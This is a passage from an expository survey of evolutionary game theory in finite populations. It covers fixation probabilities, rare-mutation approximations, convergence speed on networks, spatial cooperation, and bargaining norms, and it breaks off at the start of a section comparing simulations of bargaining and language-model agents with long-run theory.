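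Very large payoffs can have a similar effect. Nowak and colleagues calculate that if payoffs fully determine fitness (w = 1), c is zero, and a is enormous, the fixation probability in a large population is about b/(b + d), even though B is a strict equilibrium. With b = 1 and d = 2, this is one third. The mutant's fitness becomes overwhelming once it has produced just one surviving copy of itself.

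### Long-run weights when mutations are rare

Now let each offspring mutate to the other strategy with a small probability μ. If mutations are rare enough, each mutant's line either takes over or dies out before the next mutant appears. The population is then almost always uniform, and its long-run behaviour depends only on how often it moves between uniform states.

In the example with four agents, a population at B moves to A at a rate of μ × 7/32 per step, and a population at A moves to B at a rate of μ × 4/32 per step. The moves in each direction balance when the population spends 7/11 of the time at A and 4/11 at B.

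Fudenberg and Imhof (2006), in *Imitation Processes with Small Mutations*, prove that this method works for any number of strategies. The modeller builds a Markov chain with one state for each strategy. The chance of moving from "all play i" to "all play j" is the rate at which i-players mutate to j, multiplied by the fixation probability of a single j-player among i-players. As mutations become rare, the full model's stationary distribution converges to the stationary distribution of this chain. With 100 agents and three strategies, the method replaces a chain of 5,151 states with a chain of three.

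The theorem requires that, without mutation, lost strategies never return and chance eventually eliminates all but one. Two mutations in the same step must be negligibly rare compared with one, and the small chain must have a unique stationary distribution. The proof follows the population only when it is uniform. The population spends a share of time proportional to the mutation rate in mixtures of two strategies and even less in mixtures of three or more, so interactions in those larger mixtures do not matter in the limit. McAvoy (2015), in *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"*, gives another proof and extends the result to some processes that cannot reach every state from every other.

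One mutation can be enough to leave a convention here, unlike in models where leaving takes many. More than one uniform state can therefore keep positive weight in the limit, and constant ratios between mutation rates affect the outcome. If A-players in the example with four agents mutate twice as often as B-players, the ratio of time at A to time at B falls from 7:4 to 7:8, so B becomes the more common convention.

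In an example with three strategies, each of them a strict equilibrium, Fudenberg and Imhof obtain these long-run weights:

| Population and mutation rates | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 agents, equal rates | 71.6% | 6.1% | 22.3% |
| 10 agents, 2-players mutate a hundredth as often | 10.1% | 86.7% | 3.2% |
| 50 agents, equal rates | 8.2% | about 0% | 91.8% |
| 50 agents, 2-players mutate a hundredth as often | 8.2% | 0.4% | 91.4% |

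The mutation rates determine the outcome with ten agents but hardly matter with fifty. This is because fixation probabilities differ by factors that grow exponentially with population size and eventually outweigh any constant ratio of mutation rates.

The strategy favoured in a large population isn't always the risk-dominant one. *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations with strong selection and weak mutation* (Fudenberg, Nowak and colleagues, 2006) studies the case where fitness equals payoff. When there are two strict equilibria, the favoured strategy is the one with the higher average *logarithm* of payoff over all population shares. In a Stag Hunt, suppose Hare always earns 2, while Stag earns 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0.1 otherwise. Stag is payoff-dominant. It is also narrowly risk-dominant, because it earns 2.05 on average against an evenly divided population, compared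 with 2 for Hare. But the average logarithm is 0.69 for Hare and 0.48 for Stag, so a large population spends nearly all its time at Hare. Stag is harder to establish because a lone stag hunter has only one twentieth of the fitness of the hare hunters around it, while a lone hare hunter has half the fitness of the stag hunters around it.

This reversal comes from the assumption that reproduction depends on the ratio of payoffs. With a large background fitness (a small w), the logarithm is nearly linear, so the comparison again reduces to risk dominance. The same is true under the *Fermi rule*, where the probability of copying another agent is a logistic function of the payoff difference.

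In a population of two agents, only the payoffs of A against B and of B against A matter. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a strategy can then be favoured even if it is dominated, that is, even if it earns less than the other strategy against every opponent. This happens when it lowers the other strategy's payoff more than its own, an effect biologists call *spite*.

### How long a takeover lasts

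The rare-mutation method assumes that takeovers finish before the next mutation, so it depends on the *fixation time*, the average length of a successful takeover. In *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, Antal and Scheuring calculate this time for the Moran process and compare it with the neutral case, where it is N(N − 1) steps. They call fixation fast if it takes fewer steps than that and slow if it takes more.

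In large populations, fixation is fast if at least one pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the traditional sense, as in coordination games. It is slow if the stable outcome is a mixture, as in the Hawk–Dove game. The average fixation time is always the same in both directions. In the example with four agents, A and B succeed at different rates, but a successful takeover lasts 10.75 steps on average in either direction, compared with 12 steps in the neutral case.

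A takeover can happen quickly once it starts but take a long time to start. In the A/B game with 100 agents, w = ½ and a mutation rate of one in ten thousand, A takes about ten billion steps on average to replace B, or 100 million steps per agent. Nearly all of that time passes in failed takeovers and in waiting for the next mutant.

### How rare is rare enough?

Wu, Gokhale and colleagues (2011), in *How small are small mutation rates?*, measure the error of the rare-mutation method for games with two strategies. They compare its long-run weights with the exact stationary distribution and take half the sum of the absolute differences. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Their thresholds for a large population with a fixed selection intensity are:

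- In games without a stable mixture, it is sufficient for the mutation rate to be small compared with 1/(N ln N).
- In games with a stable mixture, the mutation rate has to be smaller than something of the order of exp(−N)/√N.

The first threshold reflects the fixation time, which is of the order of N ln N steps in these games. A new mutant appears about every 1/μ steps, so a takeover usually finishes before the next mutation if 1/μ is much larger than N ln N. In the second case, the mixture lasts exponentially long. The results cover the Moran process and smooth imitation rules such as the Fermi rule. Wu and colleagues speculate that they also apply to games with more strategies, provided no subset of the strategies can form a stable mixture.

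For 100 agents, 1/(N ln N) is about 0.2 percent, but the mutation rate has to be well below this. Without selection, the exact stationary distribution under the Fermi rule gives:

| Mutation rate | Share of time that 100 agents are uniform |
|---|---|
| 0.001% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 38% |
| 1% | 0.1% |

A simulation with a mutation rate of 1 percent would therefore almost never show the uniform population that the method assumes. How much this matters depends on the game. In a coordination game with strong selection, the simulated population stays close to one convention, usually with a few mutants, so the method still describes roughly the right states. In a game with a stable mixture, the simulated states are very different from those the method describes.

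### Mohseni's diagnosis

In games with a stable mixture, the replicator equation, which is the mean dynamic of imitation, also seems to contradict the Moran process. The equation predicts that both strategies survive, while the usual analysis of the Moran process predicts that only one does. Mohseni (2021), in *Essays on the Epistemology of Science*, argues that they disagree because the Moran analysis lets the mutation rate go to zero, and not, as is commonly said, because the equation describes the short and medium run and the Moran process the long run. In the zero-mutation limit, only states that are permanent without mutation can keep any weight, and a mixture is never permanent. Stochastic stability analysis therefore rules out mixtures by construction, however long the population spends in them.

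In Mohseni's example, two agents who play the same strategy get 1 each, and when A meets B, the A-player gets 3 and the B-player gets 2. Under the replicator equation, two thirds of the population end up playing A. With 100 agents and w = 0.2, a lone A-player has a 27 percent chance of taking over, while a lone B-player does so only about 6 times in 100,000. The rare-mutation method therefore puts 99.98 percent of the weight on all-A. But at a mutation rate of 1 percent, the exact stationary distribution of the Moran process peaks at 67 A-players, in agreement with the replicator equation.

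Mohseni proves that in games of this kind, the most common state is a mixture at any selection intensity if μ(N + 2) is greater than 1. For 100 agents, this requires a mutation rate above about 1 percent. Mohseni considers such rates plausible for cultural evolution, where people often make errors or innovate. Bacterial populations also meet the condition because they are so large, but human genetic evolution in bands of 50 to 150 people does not.

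The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in the example it is much stricter than needed. At a mutation rate of 0.1 percent, the population spends about four fifths of its time in mixtures. It is uniform half the time if about one birth in 4,000 is a mutation, and 95 percent of the time if about one in 70,000 is. Both rates are much higher than exp(−N)/√N, which is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ for 100 agents. Wu and colleagues' threshold describes how the required rate shrinks as the population grows, and the rate shrinks more slowly when selection is weaker. They note that if the selection intensity falls in proportion to 1/N, the milder bound of 1/(N ln N) applies to all games.

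A defender of the usual analysis could reply that mutations are sometimes rare enough for all-A to be the right prediction. Mohseni can accept this, since the objection is to taking the limit without checking the actual mutation rate. This agrees with the comparison of limits in the Hawk–Dove game above.

More seriously, mutation can create a mixture by itself. Under Mohseni's condition, this happens even when w = 0 and the game has no influence, with the peak at an even split. Under weak selection, the peak lies between the even split and the mixture that the replicator equation predicts. A persistent mixture in a simulation is therefore not enough to show that selection maintains it. Rerunning the model with w = 0 helps separate the two effects.

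Mohseni recommends calculating the stationary distribution at realistic values of N, w and μ, or simulating the process if that isn't feasible. This corrects the error caused by letting the mutation rate go to zero, but it does not shorten the time the process takes to reach the stationary distribution. In the A/B game, the replicator equation and the stationary distribution still disagree because they describe different time horizons.

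## Networks: how who meets whom changes speed and outcome

The hundred A/B agents who start at B take so long to switch to A because 34 of them have to play A before anyone else has a reason to follow. On a network, one or two neighbours playing A may be enough to give an agent a reason to switch, however large the population.

### Ellison's ring

The clearest case is a ring, which Ellison compared with uniform matching in 1993. Suppose each agent on the ring chooses A or B, plays with the neighbour on either side, revises one at a time and makes mistakes 5 percent of the time. A is the better reply if at least one neighbour plays A.

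Suppose everyone plays B and one agent switches to A by mistake. Its two neighbours would now do better with A, but the agent would do better with B. In two cases out of three, one of the neighbours revises first, which usually creates a pair of adjacent A-players. Each member of the pair has an A-playing neighbour, so neither has a reason to switch back to B, and the B-players next to the pair have a reason to switch to A. The cluster then grows at each end by about 0.9 agents per unit of time, where a unit is one revision per agent.

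A cluster of B-players in a population playing A shrinks, because the players at its ends each have a neighbour playing A. On a ring of 100, leaving all-A takes 50 mistakes, because they have to break up every pair of adjacent A-players, while leaving all-B takes only one. In the well-mixed population, it took 67 mistakes to leave all-A and 34 to leave all-B.

New clusters start at a rate of about 0.05 × 2/3 = 0.033 per agent per unit of time. On a large ring, the share of agents that no cluster has reached by time t is then roughly

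exp(−0.033 × 0.9 × t²),

which falls to one half after about five revisions per agent. The time is the same for a thousand agents and a million, because a longer ring also has more places where clusters can start. The well-mixed population of 100 needed about 3 × 10¹⁷ revisions per agent. Rarer mistakes do much less harm on the ring, too. The time is inversely proportional to the square root of the mistake rate, so halving the rate makes the wait only about 1.4 times as long.

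Ellison and colleagues summarise the idea behind the original proof. Even in the worst case, where nobody outside a small stretch of the ring ever plays A, everyone inside it will very probably be playing A after T periods, where T depends on the mistake rate and the length of the stretch but not on the population size. The full ring consists of many such stretches joined together, and the connections between them can only help A to spread.

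According to Weidenholzer, this kind of contagion also overcomes two objections to the well-mixed theory. In a large enough population on a ring, the risk-dominant convention is selected however mistakes are modelled, and adding a strategy that no sensible agent would choose does not change the result. But in a game with three strategies, if none is the best reply to an opponent who plays that same strategy half the time, the ring and the well-mixed population may select different conventions.

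### Close-knit groups

A small cluster is less secure on a square grid, where each agent has four neighbours. Young (2000), in *The Diffusion of Innovations in Social Networks*, gives an example in which two A-players get 3 each and two B-players get 2 each. Agents add up their payoffs from all four neighbours and make logit choices. In a two-by-two block of A-players surrounded by B-players, each member has two A-playing neighbours, so it earns 6 and would earn 4 by switching. The block is therefore stable without mistakes. But a member who switches to B by mistake loses only 2, while a B-player next to the block who switches to A by mistake loses 3, because only one of its neighbours plays A. Under logit choice, mistakes with smaller losses are more common, so the block is more likely to shrink than to grow, which Young calls the unravelling problem.

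Young uses a *potential* to find groups that resist unravelling. This number changes by exactly as much as the payoff of the agent who switches. In the A/B game, it is the sum of 2 for each link between two A-players and 1 for each link between two B-players. Under logit choice, the stationary weight of a state is proportional to exp(potential/η), so at low noise the population spends nearly all its time in the states with the highest potential.

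A group S is *r-close-knit* if the following ratio is at least r for every part of S, including S itself. The numerator is the number of links that connect members of the part to each other or to the rest of S. The denominator is the sum of the members' link counts, including links to outside S. When the part is S itself, each link between two members counts once in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so r cannot exceed one half.

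If r is above the game's tipping point, potential is highest when every member of the group plays A, even if everyone outside plays B. In the A/B game the tipping point is one third. A two-by-two block has 4 internal links and its members' link counts add up to 16, so r is one quarter. For a three-by-three block r is exactly one third, which is not enough, and for a four-by-four block it is three eighths, which is. On the ring, four agents in a row are enough.

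The test covers every part of the group because a group starts to break up at its weakest part. In Young's example, the tipping point is 0.4. One irregular group scores 0.4125 as a whole, but a strip of four agents that sticks out at the bottom scores only 0.375, so the group is liable to lose them.

A family of networks is close-knit if, for every r below one half, each agent belongs to an r-close-knit group whose size stays below some limit, however large the network. Rings and square grids both qualify. Young proves that at low enough noise, the time until nearly everyone plays the risk-dominant strategy is then bounded for the whole family. The proof generalises the argument for the ring:

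1. Fix everyone outside one close-knit group at B. The group still spends nearly all its time with every member at A.
2. A group of limited size can have only a limited number of internal arrangements and outside links, so one time limit works for all such groups.
3. Now let the outsiders revise too. Run both versions with the same random draws. Any agent who plays A in the restricted version also plays A in the full one, because additional A-players only make A more attractive.
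4. Every agent belongs to such a group, so after the time limit each plays A with probability at least 1 − δ². It follows that at least a share 1 − δ of the population plays A with probability at least 1 − δ.

The groups have to be large if A's advantage is small. If two A-players each get 1.1 instead of 2, the tipping point rises to about 0.476, and the smallest square block that passes the test has 22 agents on each side, or 484 in total.

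### Fast and slow networks as noise vanishes

Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, measure how long logit agents take to reach the state in which everyone plays the risk-dominant strategy, A. If agents switch from B to A one at a time, the potential first falls below its all-B level and later rises above it. The barrier is the largest shortfall along the way, when agents switch in the order that makes this shortfall smallest. As the noise η vanishes, the wait grows like exp(barrier/η), where the barrier is measured from the worst starting state.

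Montanari and Saberi find that the barrier grows with the number of agents, n, in very different ways:

| Network | Barrier in a large network |
|---|---|
| Grid, or any network in space with short links and limited crowding | Stays bounded |
| Grid with added random links, mostly to nearby agents | Grows at least like log n / log log n |
| Grid with added random links that often reach far away | Grows at least in proportion to n |
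| Random network in which everyone has k neighbours | Grows at least in proportion to n |
| Everyone linked to everyone | Grows in proportion to n² |

The results for random links require that A's payoff advantage not be too large. On a random network where each agent has k neighbours, it must be below k − 2. The A/B game, with an advantage of 1, is therefore slow on random networks where each agent has four or more neighbours. Kreindler and Young cite a complementary result by Young: if no agent has more than k neighbours, an advantage above k − 2 guarantees a bounded wait on any network, just as it does when agents sample k others.

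A grid and a random network can both give every agent four neighbours, but the barrier to convergence grows with the population only in the random network. Ellison had attributed fast convergence to interaction with small sets of neighbours. Montanari and Saberi conclude that it depends on whether a group can grow without having too many links to outsiders. In a random network, most groups have many such links until they contain a sizeable share of the population.

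The second row of the table also reflects a difference in what the two theorems measure. On these networks, A spreads through most of the population much as it does on a grid, but a few small, tightly connected groups keep playing B for longer. One theorem measures the time until everyone plays A, which these groups delay. Young's theorem measures the time until nearly everyone plays A, which a few such groups need not affect.

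### Independent of size but still long

A bounded wait can be far longer than any realistic time horizon. In the A/B game on a grid where each agent has four neighbours, the first A-player loses 4 because all its neighbours play B. The second and third each join next to an existing A-player and lose 1. The fourth completes a two-by-two block and gains 2. If later agents extend the block in the right order, the total shortfall peaks at 6 and returns to zero when nine A-players form a three-by-three block.

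At low noise, an agent in a population at B makes a mistake with probability about exp(−4/η). The wait therefore grows like this probability raised to the power −6/4, so making mistakes a hundred times rarer makes the wait about a thousand times as long.

With a payoff advantage of 10 percent instead of 100 percent, the block has to grow to 111 agents before it passes the barrier, which is now 24, and the wait scales as the mistake rate to the power of −6. At a mistake rate of 1 percent, the formulas give waits of 10³ for the 100 percent advantage and 10¹² for the 10 percent advantage. These are only orders of magnitude, because the theorem determines the exponent but leaves out factors that change more slowly. Both waits are independent of population size in the sense of the theorems, but only the wait for the 100 percent advantage is short enough for an ordinary simulation.

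More neighbours also raise the barrier. When each agent on a ring is linked to the k nearest agents on both sides, Montanari and Saberi's upper bound on the barrier grows with k².

### Networks with some random contacts

Many people interact with strangers as well as a few close contacts, and the contact with strangers weakens the protection that a local cluster provides. Ellison and colleagues study a ring where a revising agent looks at the two agents next to it and two drawn at random from the whole population. It chooses the best reply to these four with probability 1 − ε and the other strategy with probability ε. In the A/B game, A is the better reply if at least two of the four play it.

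A cluster of A-players is not guaranteed to grow here. The B-player at its edge has one neighbour playing A and will switch to A only if at least one of the two strangers also plays A, which is unlikely when A is rare. The A-players at the ends of the cluster also need an A-player among their two strangers to keep playing A. Without mistakes, small clusters therefore tend to shrink and disappear.

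Ellison and colleagues nevertheless prove that the model has fast convergence if ε is above 6.5 percent. To see where the threshold comes from, let x be the share of A-players and consider the arrangement that is worst for A while x is small, in which the A-players are all isolated. A share 2x of the agents then has one A-playing neighbour, and the rest have none. The chance that A is the best reply for a randomly chosen agent is

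y = 2x(2x − x²) + (1 − 2x)x² = 5x² − 4x³.

The share of A is expected to grow if ε + (1 − 2ε)y is larger than x. This condition is hardest to meet when about 14 percent play A, where ε must reach a threshold slightly below 0.065. When more than one third play A, the worst arrangement is a single cluster, but random contacts then provide enough additional A-players. At ε = 0.07, the process quickly reaches states where more than 89.5 percent play A.

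The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Real populations will not stay in the worst arrangement, so convergence could also be fast at somewhat lower noise levels.

Kreindler and Young use a related argument to bound the wait on networks of any shape. If everyone has the same number of neighbours, the share of A-players among an agent's neighbours, averaged over all agents, equals the share in the population. The logit response curve flattens near the top, so they replace it with the highest convex curve that lies nowhere above it. This lower curve never becomes less steep as more neighbours play A, so differences between neighbourhoods can raise its average value but not reduce it. If the curve stays above the share of A-players for all shares up to one half, A is expected to gain ground over that range however the agents are linked.

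At an initial error rate of 5 percent, this requires a payoff advantage of 83 percent, and the advantage in the A/B game is larger. The formula bounds the wait until a majority plays A at about 76 revisions per agent on any network where everyone has the same number of neighbours. Such networks include the random ones on which the wait grows exponentially with population size as noise vanishes. A simulation with 5 percent errors can therefore show A spreading quickly on the same network where a theorem about vanishing errors correctly predicts a long wait.

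### How long agents take to settle

Many simulations have no mistakes and stop once nobody wants to switch. They measure how long a population takes to reach *some* equilibrium from a random start, rather than how long it takes to escape an inferior one.

Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, ran 30 million simulations on each of a set of networks with 30 agents and an average of four neighbours per agent. The networks differed in *clustering*, the tendency of an agent's neighbours to be neighbours of each other, and in how much the number of neighbours varied between agents. In coordination games, more clustering lengthened the time to equilibrium, while more variation in the number of neighbours, with a few highly connected hubs, shortened it. The average distance between agents summarised both effects well, as larger distances went with longer times.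 In games where agents prefer to differ from their neighbours, all these effects reversed. The published version of the study also reports support from twenty empirical networks, including friendships in a karate club and associations among wild zebras.

Longer times on clustered networks are compatible with Young's theorem because the two results concern different things. Xia and colleagues count how many times agents change strategy, so revisions that leave a strategy unchanged add no time. In their coordination games, clustered networks had fewer equilibria, and populations more often ended with everyone playing the same strategy. Reaching that state takes more changes than stopping at a mix of A and B. In a row of agents playing ABABA, for example, the middle agent may switch to B and back to A before everyone plays A. On a network where such a mix is stable, the population settles sooner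 but may need mistakes to leave that mix.

The number of stable patchworks can be very large. In one of their examples, hubs form a chain, and each hub also has m neighbours who are linked to no one else. If m is at least 4, each hub in the A/B game can keep to either convention along with these neighbours, whatever the other hubs do. A chain of twenty hubs therefore has 2²⁰ equilibria, more than a million. A simulation without noise will end in one of them, but the long-run theory does not predict which one.

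Averages over a whole network can also miss the part that causes the delay. *Convergence rates of random-order best-response dynamics in public good games on networks* (Misiak and Dziubiński, 2026) studies agents who choose how much to contribute to a good that their neighbours also enjoy. An agent's best contribution is 1 − δS, or zero if that is negative, where S is the total its neighbours contribute. The paper compares two networks of five agents whose adjacency matrices have the same eigenvalues, which researchers often use to predict speed. One is a star, with four agents linked to a fifth, and the other is a square of four agents plus one with no links. Near δ = ½, agents on the square settle very slowly, while those on the star settle quickly.

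The difference arises because different agents remain active in each network. On the star, the four outer agents contribute so much that the centre contributes nothing once δ is above one quarter. The outer agents have no links to each other, so they then stop adjusting almost at once. On the square, all four agents remain active and keep responding to one another. Close to equilibrium, their distance from it shrinks by a fraction of about 1 − 2δ per round of revisions, which is only 2 percent at δ = 0.49.

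Misiak and Dziubiński attribute slow convergence on larger networks to particular subgraphs. In some of these, the agents nearly settle, but then one who had contributed nothing starts to contribute, and its neighbours have to adjust again. Which subgraphs slow convergence depends on δ. In this game, agents benefit from contributing less when their neighbours contribute more, so the same subgraphs may not be the ones that slow a coordination game.

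### When the network changes which convention wins

In the A/B game under logit choice, the network affects the speed but not the selected convention. All-A has the highest potential on every network because each link contributes 2, the most it can. With uniform mistakes, the network can also affect which convention is selected. On a star, the outer agents always want to match the centre, so a single mistake there can move the population from B to A or from A to B if enough outer agents revise before the centre does. Both conventions are therefore stochastically stable. Logit choice still selects A on the star, because the centre loses twice as much from a mistake at A as from one at B.

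The number of neighbours also matters if agents have tastes of their own. In another of Young's examples, people choose between two computers. Computer A is worth 8 to its owner, plus 1 for each neighbour who also has it. Computer B is worth 4 for each neighbour who also has it, and nothing on its own. With k neighbours, everyone gets k + 8 if all choose A and 4k if all choose B, so B is better for everyone when k is at least 3. The potential per agent is k/2 + 8 at A and 2k at B, so B has the higher potential only when k is at least 6. With three to five neighbours each, the population therefore spends most of the very long run with A, the worse computer.

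People may also be able to change whom they meet. *Local Conventions* (Ely, 2002) lets agents choose a location as well as a strategy, and finds that only efficient strategies survive if agents revise both together. In the Stag Hunt, suppose everyone hunts hare at one location and another is empty. If one agent moves to the empty location by mistake and hunts stag, the next agent to revise can earn 3 by joining it and hunting stag, instead of 2 by staying. Others then have the same reason to move. A hare hunter who settles somewhere new attracts nobody from a place where people earn 3. The population can therefore switch from hare to stag after few mistakes, however large it is, but switching back takes many.

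Weidenholzer gives a similar explanation for the contrast with the ring, where a risk-dominant strategy spreads because neighbours have to adapt to it. Agents who can move leave instead. Ely finds that the efficient strategy is still played a positive share of the time even as moves become very rare compared with changes of strategy. The result depends on everyone being free to move. In a model by Anwar that Weidenholzer reports, some agents must stay where they are, and both conventions can persist at different locations.

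In models where agents choose their links directly, the cost of a link can decide the outcome. Weidenholzer reports that the risk-dominant convention prevails when this cost is low. When it is high, two of the three models surveyed select the payoff-dominant convention, and either convention is possible in the third.

These predictions concern populations that have had time to leave inferior equilibria. In shorter simulations, the network can determine where a population gets stuck. In *Effects of Network Characteristics on Reaching the Payoff-Dominant Equilibrium in Coordination Games*, Buskens and Snijders (2015) simulated more than 100,000 networks of 2 to 25 agents. For a limited range of payoffs, populations reached the payoff-dominant equilibrium more often if the network was dense, centralised and not divided into separate segments. Segmentation also made it more likely that both strategies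 survived. In *Topological Traps Control Flow on Real Networks*, Roca, Lozano and colleagues (2010) found that populations on real social networks failed to coordinate over a wide range of parameters, whereas populations on most artificial networks coordinated. They attribute this to links between agents with very different numbers of neighbours, in regions with few alternative paths. A simulation on a standard artificial network may therefore overstate how easily a convention spreads.

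### Low noise and large populations in spatial games

On a large network, the state in which every agent follows a convention is very unlikely. With 10,000 agents who each make mistakes 1 percent of the time, about 100 will be deviating at any moment. Stochastic stability avoids this problem by letting the noise vanish while the population stays fixed. Miękisz (2018), in *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics*, therefore adds a second concept, *ensemble stability*. A convention is ensemble stable if, at low but fixed noise in a large enough population, nearly all the stationary weight lies on that convention and its small perturbations.

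Miękisz reports spatial games with three strategies in which the two concepts select different conventions. At a given noise level, the population can play the stochastically stable strategy arbitrarily rarely. As the noise falls, the population switches abruptly from one convention to the other.

A simplified calculation illustrates how this can happen. Suppose convention X has a potential that is higher than Y's by 0.01 per agent. At Y, however, any agent can switch to a third strategy at a cost of only 1, while all mistakes at X are far more expensive. If the mistakes are independent, the total weight of Y and its perturbations relative to X is

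[(1 + exp(−1/η)) × exp(−0.01/η)]ᴺ.

The first factor counts the ways agents at Y can deviate with little loss of payoff, and the second is X's advantage in potential. With 1,000 agents and η = 0.4, Y has about 10²³ times as much weight as X. At η = 0.2, X has more than 10¹⁸ times as much weight as Y. Stochastic stability selects X, which is correct once the noise is low enough. But at η = 0.4, a larger population only increases Y's relative weight. This differs from the two-strategy games in Sandholm's theorem, where lower noise and a larger population always favoured the same state.

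### Cooperation on lattices

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defection is the better reply to any behaviour, so agents who choose best replies defect on every network. Agents who imitate can cooperate instead, because a cooperator surrounded by cooperators may earn more than a defector surrounded by defectors.

In *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos* (1992), Martin Nowak and Robert May study agents on a square grid who play with their eight nearest neighbours and with themselves. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector playing a cooperator gets b, and all other payoffs are zero. All agents then simultaneously copy the strategy of whoever scored highest in their neighbourhood, themselves included.

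Whether cooperators or defectors advance depends on the shape of the boundary between them. Along a straight boundary, a defector touches three cooperators and earns 3b, while neighboring cooperators earn 6. If b is below 2, the defectors there switch and the cooperators advance. At the corner of a square block of defectors, a defector touches five cooperators and earns 5b. A cooperator can earn at most 9, so defectors advance at corners if b is above 1.8. When b is between 1.8 and 2, both happen at once, producing an endlessly shifting pattern in which about 32 percent of agents cooperate. The replicator equation for a well-mixed population instead predicts that cooperators die out.

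Bernardo Huberman and Natalie Glance objected in *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993) that members of real populations don't all update at the same time. When they let agents update one at a time in the same model, cooperation disappeared. The geometry suggests that this happens because defectors along a straight boundary switch one by one, which leaves some of them between two new cooperators. Such a defector touches five cooperators and earns more than 9, so its neighbours copy it. Under simultaneous updating, the whole row switches together, so no defector is left in that position.

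Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 that cooperators can also survive with one-at-a-time updating, though for other values of b. The objection therefore does not refute spatial cooperation in general, but it does show that a result for one payoff value under simultaneous updating may come from the updating scheme. Rerunning the simulation with one-at-a-time updating is an easy way to check.

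### A rule for weak selection

Theory and simulation are easier to compare when selection is weak. Hisashi Ohtsuki, Christoph Hauert and colleagues derived a simple condition in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks* (2006). A cooperator pays c for each neighbour, and each neighbour receives b. In every step, a random agent dies and its neighbours compete to fill the empty place, with chances proportional to their fitness. On a large network where everyone has k neighbours, selection favours cooperators replacing defectors if

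b/c > k.

The ring, with k = 2, shows where the rule comes from. Consider the boundary between a long row of cooperators and a long row of defectors:

- If the cooperator at the boundary dies, the candidates are a cooperator with two cooperating neighbours, who earns 2b − 2c, and a defector with one, who earns b. The cooperator has the advantage if b > 2c.
- If the defector at the boundary dies, the candidates are a cooperator who earns b − 2c and a defector who earns nothing. The cooperator again has the advantage if b > 2c.

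The result depends on the order of events. Suppose instead that an agent first reproduces, with probability proportional to fitness, and its offspring then replaces a random neighbour. The boundary moves only if one of the two agents next to it reproduces. The cooperator there earns b − 2c and the defector earns b, so the defector has the advantage and selection never favours cooperation on the ring, however large b is.

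The rule also assumes a population much larger than the neighbourhood. Peter Taylor, Troy Day and Geoff Wild showed in 2007 that for N agents on a network that looks the same from every position, the threshold is (N − 2)/(N/k − 2). With four neighbours, this is 4.3 for 100 agents, 6 for 20 and 16 for 10, while for 8 agents no benefit is large enough.

As with the one-third law, "favours" means only that a single cooperator takes over with probability above 1/N. Simulations with strong selection, frequent mutation or a few large hubs don't meet the rule's assumptions, so results that differ from its prediction are not evidence against it.

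### Lattices that are too small

In a well-mixed population, using more agents mainly reduces chance fluctuations around the mean dynamic. On a lattice with three or more strategies, using more agents can also change which outcome a simulation reaches.

*Public goods games*, in which group members share the returns on contributions to a common pool, provide examples. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* (2017) describes one with defectors, cooperators who contribute, and punishers who contribute and also pay to fine defectors. On the lattice, the punishers eventually won, even though the cooperators had the advantage of not paying to punish. Cooperators and punishers formed separate territories and competed separately with the defectors. The punishers did better in this competition, so they won without having to beat the cooperators directly. The process took hundreds of Monte Carlo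 steps, each of which gives every agent an average of one chance to revise its strategy.

Such an outcome requires enough space for the competing territories to form and survive. A winning combination of strategies may arise in only a few places and take a long time to organise. On a small lattice, one of these strategies can die out by chance first, and without mutation, players who only imitate others cannot bring it back. The pattern may also be larger than the lattice.

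These effects appear in populations that most modellers would consider large. According to *Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (2011), a lattice with fewer than 2,000 agents on each side, or four million in total, may not reach the most stable solution for some parameters in a game with both kinds of punishment. *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017) used lattices with 400 to 6,000 agents on each side and ran simulations for 10⁴ to 10⁶ Monte Carlo steps.

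More runs on a small lattice do not solve the problem, because the same strategy can die out in all of them. *Statistical physics of human cooperation* recommends a more direct test. The modeller divides a large lattice into regions and fills each with a different subset of the strategies. Each region runs on its own until its pattern settles. The modeller then opens the borders and observes which pattern invades the others. This avoids waiting for a rare pattern to arise by chance, and it can reveal that the mixture a small simulation settled on would lose to one that never formed there.

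## Simulations set beside the long-run theory: bargaining norms and language-model agents

In two published models, researchers derived a long-run prediction and also simulated the agents. The agents in one model divide a pie, and those in the other are language models that run farms.

### Bargaining from memory

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, study agents who bargain in pairs over a pie. Each agent demands 30, 50 or 70 percent without knowing what the other will demand. If the two demands add up to no more than 100 percent, both agents get what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing. An agent's payoffs are therefore:

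| Agent's demand | Opponent demands 30 | Opponent demands 50 | Opponent demands 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| 70 | 70 | 0 | 0 |

The equilibria in pure strategies are 50 against 50 and 30 against 70.

In each period the computer draws N/2 random pairs from a population of N, so an agent plays once per period on average. Agents remember what their last m opponents demanded and expect the next opponent to choose among the three demands with the same frequencies. They make the demand with the highest expected payoff, except that with probability ε they pick one of the three at random. A random pick is the best demand a third of the time, so ε = 0.2 produces a mistake about 13 percent of the time.

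If a share l of the opponents' demands an agent remembers are 30s and a share h are 70s, the agent expects 30 from demanding 30, 50 × (1 − h) from demanding 50 and 70 × l from demanding 70. An agent who remembers only 50s keeps demanding 50 until 70s have replaced more than 40 percent of those memories, when 30 becomes the better choice. An agent who remembers only 30s and 70s never demands 50, because 70 succeeds against the same opponents and yields more.

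Without mistakes, the population can therefore settle into either of two lasting patterns. In one, which Axtell and colleagues call the equity norm, everyone demands 50. In the other, the *fractious* regime, agents switch between demanding 30 and 70 as their recent experience changes, and never learn to compromise. Pairs in this regime often demand too much and get nothing, or demand too little and leave part of the pie unclaimed. In one run, agents averaged about a quarter of the pie each, half of what equal sharing provides.

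### Why equal sharing wins in the very long run

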